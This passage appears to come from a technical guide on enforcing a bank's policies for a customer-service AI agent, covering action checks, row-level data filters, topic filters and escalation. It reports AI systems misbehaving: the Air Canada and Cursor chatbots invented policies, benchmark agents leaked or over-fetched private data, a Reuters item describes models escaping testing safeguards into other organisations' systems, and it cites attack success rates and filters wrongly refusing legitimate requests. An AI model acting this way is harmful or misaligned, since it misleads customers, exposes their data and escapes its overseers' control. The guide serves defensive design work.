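LEANGUARD had zero violations partly because the researchers counted violations with the same rules the system enforces. Yu and colleagues evaluated NOMOS against a separate set of hand-written rules, which is a harder test.

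### Keeping the prompt and the checks in step

Small edits to a policy can have surprising effects. In one of AWS's examples, a shop gives discounts on bulk orders except for limited-edition products. Somebody then adds a condition that limits the exception to orders of more than 200 items. An order for 73 limited-edition items now gets a discount that it didn't get before, even though the longer rule looks stricter. Cedar's analysis compares the two versions and shows that the new one is more permissive.

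The analysis also checks for conflicts when a company attaches its rules to the gateway, and rejects the set if it finds any. It can't determine which of two conflicting rules the company intended. Some conflicts are hard to find by examining rules one at a time. Yu and colleagues built a file of two rules in which one blocked the tool the other depended on. Each rule was fine by itself, and NOMOS loaded both without reporting the conflict.

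If the bank states its refund limit in both the prompt and the check, the two can drift apart. Suppose it raises the limit to $150, and a customer with $80 in earlier refunds asks for another $60, which would bring her total to $140:

- If the bank updates only the prompt, the agent promises her the $60 and the check rejects it. The rejection appears in the logs, so somebody will probably notice.
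- If the bank updates only the check, the agent tells her that she can have just $20. It never requests the $60, so there is nothing for the check to reject and no error to find.

Zwerdling and colleagues acknowledge the second problem in its general form. A check that runs before a tool call can't detect a call the agent should have made but didn't.

The simplest precaution is to store the limit once and have the software insert it into both places. That works for a number, but less well for a rule with several conditions. NOMOS keeps the policy's original sentence with each rule and returns it when the rule blocks a call, so the model at least sees that wording even if its prompt is out of date. After any change, the bank should rerun its boundary cases on the whole agent, because a test of the check alone would not show that the agent had offered the customer $20.

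### Whether rule sets become unmanageable or too rigid

A large company has far more policy than these experiments covered. The airline's policy is 1,242 words long, and its solver version ran to hundreds of lines. AWS, which sells tools for managing policies, warns that the task becomes "intractable" without proper tooling. According to its documentation, AWS's own engine accepts at most 25 rules that depend on earlier events in the session.

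Translation also gets worse as documents get longer. When Zwerdling and colleagues added irrelevant rules to the end of the airline's policy, GPT-4o's score for finding the right passages (which combines how many it found with how many of its finds were correct) fell from 0.80 to between 0.65 and 0.67. A real bank's policy could easily be a hundred times as long.

Rigid rules can also make an agent worse at ordinary tasks. Sankar and colleagues tested LEANGUARD against attackers in seven kinds of application, with rules that let the agent read but not make changes. The success rate of direct attacks fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, but the success rate on ordinary tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%. Success on ordinary tasks didn't fall in the telecoms application, where those tasks needed no changes. So the harm came from how little the rules allowed, and the same technique with better-chosen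 permissions would have done less of it.

It is difficult to choose a rule that blocks attacks without also blocking legitimate work. Yu and colleagues broadened one rule for an agent that used the messaging service Slack, because the original never took effect. The change reduced successful attacks from 15 in 105 attempts to none, but it also reduced the success rate on legitimate tasks from 57.1% to 14.3%. Many of those tasks required the agent to act on names it had found by reading, which is also how the attacks worked.

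These are good reasons not to turn a whole policy into code, but weaker reasons to leave out the refund limit, which is short, easy for a program to check, and expensive to get wrong. A long policy also causes trouble in a prompt, as the tests with a bank's full set of documents showed. The bank can enforce the few rules where a mistake would do real harm and leave most of the rest to the prompt. It can also let staff record exceptions that the check will accept, though if they have to approve exceptions every day, the limit is probably wrong.

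## Data access: limiting what the agent can read

The bank can enforce its refund limit by checking write calls. Its third rule, that the agent reads only the logged-in customer's accounts, needs a different control because reading the wrong account changes no record, and some action checks, including PolicyGuard, skip calls that only read data.

### Two designs for the same rule

A bank could let its customer service agent read every account and tell it in the prompt to discuss only the caller's. Or the bank could have the database return only the caller's accounts, whatever the agent requests.

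Suppose Maria Lopez asks for her balance, and the bank has two customers with that name. In the first design, the agent may search by name, get both records and have to choose between them. If it chooses wrongly, one customer sees the other's balance, even though nobody tried to trick the agent. In the second design, the search returns only one record.

Withholding the other record works because a model's output depends only on its training, the input it receives and chance. Let *B* be another customer's balance, *X* everything the model receives and *Y* its output. If the training data didn't include *B*, then

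I(*B*; *Y*) ≤ I(*B*; *X*),

where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. If nothing the model receives depends on that balance, the right-hand side is zero, so the output reveals nothing about it either. The model could still make up a number, but that number would tell the customer nothing about the real balance.

The bank could undo this protection by training the model on old customer chats. Error messages can also reveal to a customer which account numbers exist, if the database returns "access denied" for a real account and "not found" for an invented number. Returning the same empty result in both cases avoids this.

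### How well agents withhold data they can read

In *CRMArena-Pro*, Huang, Prabhakar and colleagues (2025) tested something close to the first design. They filled customer databases with invented records and gave agents general tools to search them. They then asked the agents for information they should refuse to reveal: other customers' details, internal sales figures and confidential company procedures. They ran the tests with a standard prompt and again with added instructions to decline such requests.

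These are some of the results for a company that sells to other businesses, with each request made in a single message:

| Model | Refusals, standard prompt | Refusals, added instructions | Tasks completed, standard prompt | Tasks completed, added instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.4% | 24.2% | 38.8% | 33.1% |
| o1 | 0.4% | 24.2% | 13.2% | 12.6% |
| GPT-4o | 0.0% | 34.2% | 12.2% | 9.5% |
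| GPT-4o mini | 0.0% | 62.9% | 8.5% | 8.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.0% | 1.7% | 20.6% | 22.5% |

With the standard prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro refused one of 240 requests for confidential information. The added instructions helped most models, but even GPT-4o mini still refused less than two-thirds of the time. In multi-turn conversations, it refused 47.9% of the time with the instructions.

Task completion fell less consistently. With single messages, it fell by more than a percentage point for only two of the nine models. In longer conversations, it fell for seven of the nine, including an 11-point drop for Gemini 2.0 Flash. The refusal rates don't show how often agents leaked data, because an agent could fail to refuse and still not find what the user wanted.

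These models are now out of date. Newer ones do better in later tests but still make mistakes. Fei, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control*, gave models a question, a job role and a list of the data that role could use. The model had to write a database query or refuse. GPT-5 broke the access rules in 2.6% of cases on the easiest of three sets of databases and 17.8% on the hardest. Some of these violations wouldn't have exposed anything, because the model should have refused but wrote a query that used only permitted data.

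A smaller experiment by Fei and colleagues is closer to the bank's rule, because it limited which rows a role could read. GPT-5 broke the rules in 2.2% of cases and wrongly refused in another 9.2%. With a filter in the database, the agent wouldn't have to decide which rows a role can read.

Agents also have trouble when permitted and confidential details arrive together. *CI-Work* (2026) tested workplace agents on tasks that mixed essential information with sensitive information. The rate of privacy violations ranged from 15.8% for DeepSeek-R1 to 50.9% for Grok-3.

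### From the login to the database row

For the second design to work, the database needs a reliable way to identify the customer. AWS describes an insurance agent that passes the user's identity along with each request. At our bank, a similar system could work like this:

1. The customer logs in, and the bank's identity service confirms that she is customer 1042.
2. The service issues a signed token containing her customer number and an expiry time. If anyone changes the number, the signature no longer matches.
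3. The agent's software verifies the token and opens a session for her alone. The software keeps the token and never passes it to the model.
4. The model outputs a tool call for a balance. The software sends the call to the gateway with the token, and the gateway verifies the token and applies the bank's rules for tool calls.
5. The gateway exchanges the token for a temporary credential that permits only reading customer 1042's account data.
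6. The database takes the customer number from this credential and adds it as a condition to every query. This is a row-level filter.

Suppose the model requests account 7731, which belongs to somebody else. With the filter, the database in effect runs this query:

```
SELECT balance FROM accounts
WHERE account_id = 7731 AND customer_id = 1042;
```

The first condition comes from the model and the second from the login. No row meets both, so the result is empty. Even if the model left out the account number and requested every balance in the bank, it would get only this customer's.

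In AWS's example, the software chooses a temporary credential based on the user's group, such as policyholders or claims adjusters. A credential shared by all customers can't distinguish one from another on its own, so the bank has to pass the customer's individual number through to the database.

AWS warns that passing the original login token to every service, though simpler, can give a service more permissions than it needs. An attacker who took over one service could then use the token at another. The draft specification of the Model Context Protocol, the standard that AWS's gateway uses, forbids passing tokens through this way. It requires each server to check that a token was issued for that server.

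### The confused deputy

The bank could give the agent a single service account, a login meant for software, with permission to read everyone's records, instead of passing each customer's identity to the database. Suppose a customer then writes, "Can you check my mother's balance? Her account is 7731." If the model puts that number in a tool call, the access check passes because the service account may read account 7731, and the database returns the balance. The check should have tested the customer's permission instead.

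Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem. The name comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, which describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. A compiler, a program that translates code, had permission to write in its own directory so that it could save usage statistics. The company's billing file was in the same directory. A user entered that file's name as the destination for debugging output, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

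The user had no permission to write to the billing file, but the compiler did. Hardy traced the fault to the fact that the compiler had two sets of permissions, its own and the user's, and no way to specify which one it was using.

Hardy considered having the compiler reject the billing file's name, but the directory contained other sensitive files, and somebody would have had to update the compiler whenever a new one appeared. The bank would have a similar problem if each tool checked account ownership separately, because the balance tool might have the check while a new statements tool lacked it. A filter in the database covers both tools, as long as both connect with the customer's credential.

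Hardy's own solution was a capability, a reference that identifies a file and grants permission to use it. The bank's software could similarly give the model two references, "account A" and "account B", that work only in this customer's session. The model could then choose between her two accounts but could not refer to her mother's.

A shared service account is still fine for information that is the same for everyone, such as interest rates and branch opening hours.

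### Removing and masking fields

A row-level filter still lets the agent read everything in the customer's own record, including details it doesn't need. *PrivacyPeek* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents fetch such details. In one task, the agent needed two laboratory results from a patient's record. It could request those two fields or the whole record, which also contained the patient's national identity number and home address.

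Across 1,182 tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 fetched sensitive data it didn't need in 48.2% of cases, and GPT-5.1 did so in 20.6%. An instruction in the system prompt cut these rates to 36.5% and 11.8%. Both rates were still more than half their original levels, although a different instruction might have lowered them further.

Marking data as confidential didn't reliably prevent disclosure either. Five of the ten agents disclosed sensitive facts at least three percentage points more often in cases with such a marker than in cases without one. The two sets of cases contained different tasks, so the marker may not have caused the difference.

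Zhang and colleagues recommend tools that return only selected fields. Our bank's balance tool could return a balance and a date, with no address or tax number. This also protects the customer if somebody else picks up her unlocked phone and asks the agent questions. The row-level filter wouldn't help there, because she is still logged in.

When the agent needs only part of a field, the software can mask the rest. For example, it can show the agent only the last four digits of a card number, which are enough for the customer to identify the card she lost. The software keeps the full number and uses it to block the card.

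Masking a known field is deterministic. Finding personal data in free text is harder, for example when an employee has typed a customer's tax number into a note. *Why Prompt-Based Guardrails Are Not Enough*, an article by the software vendor WSO2, describes a gateway that detects a Social Security number in a customer record and masks it before the record reaches the model. WSO2 calls the resulting summary safe by construction, but the model would receive the number if the detector missed it, and WSO2 acknowledges that detecting personal data is probabilistic.

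Companies can also buy this kind of detection as part of the gateway. According to *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (AWS, 2026), AWS's safety filters can check tool inputs and outputs for sensitive data. If the bank knows which field contains the tax number, removing that field is more reliable.

### Temporary credentials and separate memories

A credential that expires after 15 minutes is useless to someone who finds it in an old file the next day. The expiry doesn't limit what the agent can read during those 15 minutes, so the credential also needs a narrow scope. A short lifetime can interrupt a long chat unless the software renews the credential. The software should renew it only while the customer is still logged in. A credential issued just before the customer logs out may still work for a few more minutes.

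Notes that the agent keeps between conversations can bypass all these limits. Lahjouji and Colaco (2026), in *Agents That Know Too Much*, warn that data saved in one user's session can surface in another user's. Suppose a customer tells the agent that she is planning a divorce and wants an account in her own name, and the agent saves a note. A month later, her husband asks about their joint account, and a search of the agent's memory brings up her plans.

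The bank can prevent this by storing each note under the customer number from the login and searching only the current customer's notes. If it searched everyone's notes and told the model to ignore the irrelevant ones, it would be returning to the first design.

If several agents work together, the bank has to protect private data in more places. *AgentLeak* (2026) tests for private data in shared memory, logs and messages between agents, which a check on the final reply doesn't cover.

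### Harmless facts that reveal something together

Fields that are harmless separately may reveal restricted information when combined. Fei and colleagues give the example of someone who isn't allowed to see a colleague's salary but can calculate it by multiplying her hourly wage by her hours worked, both of which are visible to him or her. Their benchmark doesn't count this as a violation, because each column is permitted.

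Averages can cause the same problem across customers. Suppose the bank's agent can report the average savings of customers on a street, and only two live on this one. If the average is $6,000 and the customer asking has $4,000, her neighbour has

2 × 6,000 − 4,000 = $8,000.

The bank could refuse to give averages for fewer than ten people, but a customer could combine two answers. If she gets the average for 11 people and then for the same group without her neighbour, the neighbour's savings are

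11 × (first average) − 10 × (second average).

Differential privacy, one of the methods Lahjouji and Colaco describe, makes this harder by limiting how much any one person's record can affect the published results, usually by adding random noise. The noise makes the answers less accurate, and the protection weakens as people ask more questions. For a support agent, it's easier to leave out the tool for averages, since customers rarely need it.

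The model can also draw conclusions about the customer from her own records. In one type of *PrivacyPeek* task, an agent could infer sensitive facts, such as a pregnancy, from a list of purchases. When the researchers asked about these facts afterward, the ten agents disclosed them 53% of the time on average, the highest rate for any type of task. Our bank could give the agent monthly spending totals instead of individual purchases, but then the agent couldn't help a customer dispute a purchase.

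Among the controls they surveyed, Lahjouji and Colaco found that only information-flow control addresses both combined data and inferences across a session. It labels sensitive data and keeps the labels attached as software combines the data, much as FORGE tracks the influence of untrusted text. The labels can stop a result from going to the wrong place, but somebody still has to decide which combinations are sensitive.

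### Restrictions at US banks

Several large and mid-sized US banks have begun to restrict what their internally developed agents can access, according to Reuters' *Some U.S. banks tighten AI-agent controls on concern about models escaping safeguards* (November 23, 2026). The article covers agents built for any purpose, not only those that talk to customers.

The banks were responding to an incident in which experimental OpenAI models escaped their testing safeguards and gained access to systems at Hugging Face, an AI company, and other organisations. Four sources told Reuters that banks were limiting what internal agents could access, for example by separating them from critical systems. Two sources said banks were tightening limits on the agents' credentials and on the activities and systems open to them. One source said banks were putting passwords and records beyond agents' reach and limiting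 how long agents could keep working.

These accounts show what banks are worried about, but not whether the measures work. The banks are worried about agents that break into systems, which is a different problem from the one with Maria Lopez's balance. The same limits help with both, because an agent with one customer's temporary credential can do less damage than one with a service account for the whole bank.

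### When the agent sees too little

Missing data can make an agent give wrong answers. Suppose a customer has $1,000 in her account and asks whether she can pay her $900 rent today. She has $300 in card payments that haven't cleared, but the bank has hidden pending payments from the agent. The agent tells her she can afford the rent, when she has only $700 available.

Fei and colleagues found a similar effect when they removed the descriptions of forbidden columns from the model's prompt. GPT-5 mini's violation rate on one set of databases rose from 12.7% to 26.8%. Most of this increase came from queries that would have produced wrong answers. Forbidden queries that would have returned the right answer fell from an average of 43 per run to 30. When the model couldn't find the data it needed, it often wrote a query with other columns instead of refusing. It also guessed the names of real forbidden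 columns about twice as often, so hiding a column's description doesn't remove the need to block access to it.

The bank can reduce such mistakes by having the tool report what it has left out. If the balance tool adds "pending payments not included", the agent has a reason to warn the customer or find someone who can check. A blank field or a zero could easily mislead the agent. Such notes are safe for fields in the customer's own record, but for other people's accounts, the bank should keep returning the same empty result whether or not the account exists.

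A filter can also block legitimate requests. If the daughter who asked about account 7731 has power of attorney for her mother, the bank should let her see the balance. The filter needs to use a list of the accounts each customer is authorised to read, not just the ones they own. If that list is out of date, the agent will have to send her to staff for something it could have handled.

Some questions involve another customer's account without requiring access to all of it. For example, a tenant may want to know whether her rent reached her landlord, who uses the same bank. The bank can give the agent a tool that takes the reference number of one of the tenant's own payments and returns only "arrived" or "not arrived", so the agent can answer without seeing the landlord's account.

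## Permitted topics: limiting what the agent says

The bank can stop its agent from revealing a neighbour's balance by never sending that balance to the model. It can't prevent investment advice this way, because the model learned about funds and shares in training and can recommend them without calling a tool.

The bank also cannot rely on keywords. Blocking every reply that contains the letters "fund" would block replies about refunds and miss "I'd go for the second one", which is advice if the second option was a fund. The remaining option is to have a model check the replies. This check can run on every reply, but the model can still misjudge them.

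People can find this hard to judge too. In *Between the Lines* (2026), Li, Williams and colleagues at the asset manager BlackRock explain that investment advice, under US regulation, typically involves a personalised recommendation to buy, sell or hold particular securities. Whether a conversation amounts to advice depends on its context, and deciding takes expert judgement.

A company can filter customers' messages, filter the agent's replies, program the path of the conversation, restrict answers to approved documents, or have the software send fixed wording. These controls are listed roughly from loosest to strictest.

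### Filtering the customer's message

An input filter receives the customer's message and usually a description of what the agent is for. It outputs a verdict, or a score that the software compares with a threshold. If the filter blocks the message, the agent never receives it and the customer gets a standard reply.

*Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes the filter that Uber uses for its customer-facing agents. Each agent has its own lists of permitted and forbidden requests, and a language model checks every message against them. Another model drafts the list of permitted requests from the agent's code, tools and product documents. The filter then runs on real traffic without blocking anything, so the team can add legitimate requests that are missing from the list.

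The researchers tested several versions on 2,000 messages and replies for four imaginary agents, one of them a bank's:

| What the filter received | Off-topic text caught | Legitimate text blocked |
|---|---|---|
| A general description of the agent | 57.3% | 3.7% |
| A list of permitted requests | 83.3% | 3.7% |
| The same list, revised after studying its errors | 93.5% | 3.6% |
| A list of forbidden requests only | 14.5% | 8.7% |
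| Both lists | 96.8% | 8.2% |

The list of forbidden requests did badly because it mostly described attacks, and off-topic questions are usually not attacks. A list that named investment advice might do much better on that topic. The revised list blocked 6.4% of legitimate text for the banking agent, the highest rate of the four. These tests were also easier than real traffic in one respect, since the researchers labelled the messages using the same list that the filter enforced. Pal and colleagues report that in production the filter blocks under 1% of legitimate traffic and lets through under 2% of what it should block.

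An input filter can't stop an agent from giving a bad answer to an acceptable question. The filter should allow "What's the difference between a savings account and a fund?", but the agent may then tell the customer to pick the fund. Short messages are also hard to filter. Uber's filter judges each message without the earlier conversation, so it has little context when a customer writes "And the other one?"

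Some messages combine a permitted request with a forbidden one, such as "Someone stole my card. Also, should I sell my shares?" In the tests, Uber's filter blocked 92.2% of such messages. If our bank's filter blocked this one, the thief could keep using the card.

### Filtering the draft reply

An output filter receives the agent's draft, preferably with the conversation so far, and passes or blocks it before the customer reads it. The software can replace a blocked draft with a standard refusal or have the agent write a new one. An output filter suits the bank's rule better than an input filter because the rule limits what the bank says, so a customer's request for advice doesn't violate it if the agent declines.

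Limiting advice is difficult when it builds up gradually. Suppose a customer mentions that she is 30 and won't need her savings for 20 years. Two replies later, the agent explains that funds suit people who can leave their money invested for a long time. It then tells her, in a later reply, which of the bank's funds has the lowest fees. The agent never tells her to buy anything, but its replies together come close to recommending that fund.

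Li and colleagues tested how well a language model detects this in invented conversations. When the conversations moved step by step towards an explicit recommendation, the model detected 92% of those with five turns and 75% of those with ten. When the advice emerged only from several harmless-looking turns taken together, it detected 54% and 42% respectively. Adding six labelled examples that resembled the conversation raised these last two rates to 83% and 84%.

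The model was often confident when it was wrong, so the bank couldn't catch most of its errors by sending only the uncertain cases to staff. The detection rates are also hard to judge, because a language model, not a lawyer, decided which conversations contained advice. The paper also doesn't report how many harmless conversations the filter flagged, which matters because a filter that flagged every conversation would have a detection rate of 100%.

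Filters can also react to words instead of meaning. In *SafePyramid*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) gave models a conversation and a written policy and had them list every rule the conversation broke. GPT-5.5, the best overall of the ten general models, sometimes mistook statements the chatbot had only quoted or denied for the chatbot's own. A filter with this fault might block a refusal such as "I can't tell you to buy the fund".

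GPT-5.5 listed exactly the right rules in 54.0% of cases when the rules were independent, and in 35.3% when some rules had exceptions or depended on others. Listing the right rules is much harder than giving a yes or no on one rule. When a smaller model, GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B, judged one rule at a time, its average score rose from 23.6% to 52.4%. The bank would probably do better with a filter that checks only for investment advice than with one that applies its whole policy.

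### Published error rates

Few papers measure filters for a single topic, so results for related tasks must serve as a rough guide. *Poly-Guard* (2025) tests Bedrock Guardrail, a ready-made filter from AWS, against finance-sector policies. *Iris Content Guard* (2026) and *PGuard* (2026) present filters for harmful content in general. *COGNIT-Guard* (2026) compares an untuned filter with a calibrated one on legitimate and illegitimate compliance questions.

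| Filter and test | Violations caught | Legitimate messages blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Bedrock Guardrail in *Poly-Guard*, three finance policies | 40–47% | 9–16% |
| *Iris Content Guard*, harmful requests | 78.6% | 5% at most |
| *PGuard*, ordinary real-world messages | – | 3.7–5.1% |
| Untuned filter in *COGNIT-Guard* | 84.6% | 35.7% |
| Calibrated filter in *COGNIT-Guard* | 98.4% | 0.4% |

The untuned filter blocked 85 of 238 legitimate compliance questions, and the calibrated one blocked only one. Many of the false alarms were caused by sensitive words that a bank's customers often use, for instance when they ask what counts as money laundering. Other companies would probably get more false alarms from the calibrated filter, because the test questions came from the field it was built for.

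When Bedrock Guardrail checked the reply as well as the request, its false-block rate fell to 4–6%, but the share of violations it caught rose only slightly.

Vendors often advertise a filter's F1 score, which combines the share of violations caught with the share of blocks that are correct. Filters with similar F1 scores can still differ greatly in how many violations they catch when held to the same limit on false alarms. In the *Iris Content Guard* tests, the Iris filter and a DeepSeek model had almost the same F1 score on requests, 88.8% and 88.5%. With each threshold set to flag at most 5% of safe requests, the Iris filter caught 78.6% of harmful requests and the DeepSeek model caught 46.6%.

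Some filters accept a company's own rules. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) lets a company choose the forbidden categories and the sensitivity for each request, so a bank could be stricter on its investment pages than elsewhere. *AdaGuard* (2026) compares its own filter with an older one, DynaGuard, both of which apply written rules. On one set of tests, the newer filter caught 74.9% of violations and DynaGuard caught 68.9%, but DynaGuard was more accurate overall because it raised fewer false alarms.

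### False blocks when violations are rare

Suppose the bank's customers send a million messages, of which 0.5% are off topic. The bank's filter catches 95% of the off-topic messages (its recall) and wrongly blocks 1% of the others.

- Of the 5,000 off-topic messages, it catches 4,750 and misses 250.
- Of the 995,000 legitimate messages, it wrongly blocks 9,950.

The filter blocks 14,700 messages in all, and the share of those blocks that are right is

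4,750 / (4,750 + 9,950) ≈ 32%.

About two in three blocked customers had asked something permitted, even though the filter is right about 99% of all messages. In general, if π is the share of off-topic messages, *r* the recall and *f* the false-positive rate (the share of legitimate messages blocked), then the share of correct blocks is

*r*π / (*r*π + *f*(1 − π)).

When π is small, *f* matters far more than *r*. Raising recall to 100% would bring the share of correct blocks only to 33%. To raise that share to 90%, the bank would have to cut the false-positive rate to about 0.05%. At 3.7%, the lowest false-positive rate for messages in the *PGuard* tests, the filter would wrongly block almost 37,000 messages, and only 11% of its blocks would be correct.

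Misses are hard to find for the same reason. The filter lets through 985,300 messages, 250 of them off topic, so a reviewer would have to read about 4,000 to expect to find one. Checking for false blocks takes much less work, because the bank only has to read a few hundred blocked messages. As Pal and colleagues point out, the bank can't work out the error rate from the number of blocks alone, because somebody has to decide which blocks were right.

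An output filter may be acceptable even if few of its blocks are correct, as long as a wrong block does little harm. When the filter wrongly rejects a draft and the agent writes another, the customer may notice only a short pause.

### Programmed dialogue

Older customer service bots matched each message to one of a fixed set of requests and sent a prewritten reply. Such a bot couldn't give investment advice unless somebody had written it beforehand. It also couldn't handle anything its designers hadn't foreseen, and it took a lot of work to build and update.

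Rebedea, Dinu and colleagues (2023), in *NeMo Guardrails*, combined this approach with a language model. In their toolkit, from the chip company NVIDIA, a developer writes short paths called flows:

```
define flow investment advice
  user ask for investment advice
  bot inform cannot answer
```

When a customer writes "Where should I put my bonus?", the toolkit works like this:

1. A language model reduces the message to a short label, here "ask for investment advice". Similar messages that the developer has labelled serve as examples.
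2. The software looks for a flow that starts with this label and takes the next step from it.
3. The model writes a reply that carries out the step, here a refusal.

The second step is deterministic, but the other two depend on the model. If the model mislabels the message as "ask about savings accounts", the software follows the wrong flow. If no flow matches, the model chooses the next step itself. The model also writes the reply, so it could decline to advise and then mention that most people choose the fund. Rebedea and colleagues recommend against using the toolkit as the only protection where safety is at stake.

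Current products use the same idea. According to De Leon's *What Are AI Guardrails?*, Salesforce's Agent Script sets out which steps an agent can take, and in what order, before the agent starts work. This is useful for a procedure such as replacing a card, but it doesn't fix what the model writes within each step.

### Answers from approved documents

The bank can also limit the agent to answers that the bank's approved documents support. The software searches those documents for passages relevant to the customer's question and gives them to the model. The model then bases its reply on the passages or tells the customer that they don't contain the answer.

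If the bank only tells the model to stick to the passages, this is still a prompted instruction. To enforce it, the software can have a second model judge whether the passages support the draft, and block any draft that fails. Rebedea and colleagues tested this in 2023 on a mix of true answers and subtly false ones, and the models judged 80% correctly. In *Helping Customers in Distress* (2026), Atreya, Wagner and colleagues report over 95% accuracy for output filters that detect made-up content. They built the filters for an agent at the British bank NatWest that handles reports of fraud and disputed payments. The two tests used different material, so the improvement may be larger or smaller than it appears from these figures.

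The search can miss the right passage or return one that is out of date. A reply can also match its source and still mislead. For example, "We refund up to $100 a month" would mislead a customer who has only $20 of that limit left.

This method doesn't enforce the bank's advice rule by itself either. If a brochure describes a fund as suitable for people who can invest for five years, the agent could quote it to a customer who has just said she can wait ten. The brochure supports every word of the answer, but she may well take it as a recommendation.

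### Fixed wording for sensitive subjects

For a few subjects, the software can send text that somebody at the bank has approved, without letting the model rewrite it. For example, whenever a filter detects a request for investment advice, the software could reply, "I can't advise you on investments, but you can book an appointment with one of our advisers."

The filter can still miss a request for advice, or send this text to somebody who only wanted to know when her fund pays out. Because the text is fixed, a customer who rephrases her question will get the same two lines again. This is particularly bad for somebody in distress, who should be talking to a person. And if the approved text is wrong, every customer who triggers it gets that wrong answer.

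A fixed disclaimer is a weaker measure because adding "This is not financial advice" below a recommendation leaves the recommendation in place. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority expects operational safeguards to back up such disclaimers, according to *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026).

### Wrong answers on permitted topics

An agent that stays on a permitted topic can still give wrong information. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that someone who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to the airline's actual policy, which didn't allow applications after travel.

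Moffatt bought two full-price tickets, applied for the refund within days and didn't get it. An Air Canada employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words". The airline argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot told people. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). It found that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It also saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the site against another. It ordered Air Canada to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, of which 650.88 was damages and the rest interest and fees.

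The second case involved Cursor, an AI tool for programmers. In April 2025, users found that switching devices logged them out. One contacted support and got an email from "Sam" saying this was "expected behavior" under a new login policy. According to eWeek, the email described "one device per subscription as a core security feature". Goldman (2025) reported in *A customer support AI went rogue* that there was no such policy and that Sam was a language model. Users posted about it online, and some reportedly cancelled their subscriptions. A cofounder apologised and wrote that the company was investigating a bug that logged people out.

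A topic filter would have passed both replies, since an airline's chatbot should discuss fares and a software company's support agent should discuss logins. A check against approved documents would have had a better chance of catching the errors. In Moffatt's case, the chatbot linked to the page with the correct policy, and a working check would have detected the contradiction.

However, Air Canada never explained to the tribunal how its chatbot worked. If the chatbot displayed an incorrect sentence that an employee had written, the airline was already using fixed wording. In that case, it needed someone to check the text against the policy when it was written and whenever the policy changed.

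Checking Cursor's email against documents should have found no support for a one-device limit and blocked the email. The check couldn't have supplied the right answer, because the company was still looking for the cause. A programmed path for login problems could have collected the details and passed them to an engineer.

Rebedea and colleagues describe another check that might have caught Sam's email. The software has the model answer the same question several times and compares the results, since invented answers tend to vary. On 20 questions with false premises, GPT-3.5 declined to answer or warned of a possible error 65% of the time without the check and 95% of the time with it. The check wouldn't help if the model invented the same policy every time or repeated a mistake from its source.

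### Delay and streaming

Many chat products stream replies, showing each word as the model produces it. An output filter that needs the whole reply prevents this. If the agent takes six seconds to write a reply and the filter takes a tenth of a second to judge it, the customer waits 6.1 seconds to see any text instead of starting to read almost immediately. Nearly all of that time is spent waiting for the agent to finish.

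The filter can be very fast. Pal and colleagues' model outputs a single word fragment as its verdict, and about 93% of its input is the same for every request, so the software can reuse most of the computation. In load tests, 90% of calls took 61 milliseconds or less, not counting network delays. A filter takes longer if it writes out its reasoning first, and this may not improve its verdicts much. In *DynaGuard* (2025), leaving the reasoning out changed the F1 score by only 1.3 points.

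The bank could show the reply while the filter is still checking it, then delete it if the filter rejects it. By then, the customer may have already read the recommendation or taken a screenshot.

A compromise is to hold back each sentence until a filter has checked it along with everything before it. This shortens the wait, but early sentences may pass because they become advice only when the last one is added. "Savings accounts are safe but pay little" is harmless until the agent adds "so at your age I'd look elsewhere". The filter can stop the final sentence, but the customer is left with half an answer. Because this rule is so important, the bank might reasonably stream replies about card deliveries and hold back any that mention investments until the filter has checked the whole reply.

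### Customers refused legitimate help

Suppose a customer writes, "A man told me to move my savings into a crypto fund and now I can't get them out." An input filter may well classify this as a question about investments and send her the standard text about booking an adviser. But she is reporting fraud, and the money gets harder to recover while she waits for an appointment. The bank should check messages for signs of fraud before it checks them for forbidden topics.

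External filters can become the main source of wrongful refusals. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) tested safe prompts on a model with a filter in front of it. The filter blocked 24 of them, and the model refused only three more. The filter also cut the share of harmful prompts that got an answer from 73.2% to 2.4%.

Small error rates also add up over a conversation. If one filter wrongly blocks 1% of messages, another wrongly blocks 1% of replies, and their errors are independent, then a customer with ten legitimate messages and ten acceptable replies has a

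1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%

chance of at least one false block.

Some restrictions affect particular groups of customers. NatWest's agent blocks messages that aren't in English, which makes its filters easier to test but excludes customers who can't describe a fraud in English. Uber's filter rejects prompts over a length limit without evaluating them, and these prompts made up 2.1% of production traffic. With a similar limit at our bank, a customer who pasted in a long letter about a disputed payment could be refused solely because of the letter's length.

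*CivicShield* (2026), a design for government chatbots, estimates that its seven layers of protection would wrongly refuse 7.8% of questions if each could block on its own. It proposes letting some layers only add to a risk score, and having the chatbot direct people to another service instead of turning them away. It estimates that this would bring wrongful refusals below 3%, but nobody has tested that estimate on real users. Our bank could do something similar by including a phone number and a button to reach staff in every standard refusal, so that a customer who is wrongly blocked loses a few minutes but still gets help.

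## Required steps and mandatory escalation to a person

The bank's fourth rule requires the agent to hand every report of fraud to a person. A button to reach staff isn't enough, because it helps only the customers who press it. The other three rules forbid something, so the bank can enforce them by blocking or withholding, but that doesn't work for the fourth, which requires an action. If a customer writes that somebody is using her missing card, and the agent replies with tips on choosing a safe PIN, the agent has broken the rule without doing anything that a check would reject.

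### Forbidding and requiring

Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) examines monitors that watch a program's steps and stop the program when it is about to break a rule. It shows that such monitors can enforce only safety properties, which require that some "bad thing" never happens, so they cannot enforce a liveness property, which requires that some "good thing" does happen.

The formal definition depends on when a violation becomes final. Let σ be everything that happens in a conversation, and σ[..*i*] its first *i* steps. A rule is a safety property if, for every σ that breaks it, there is some *i* such that

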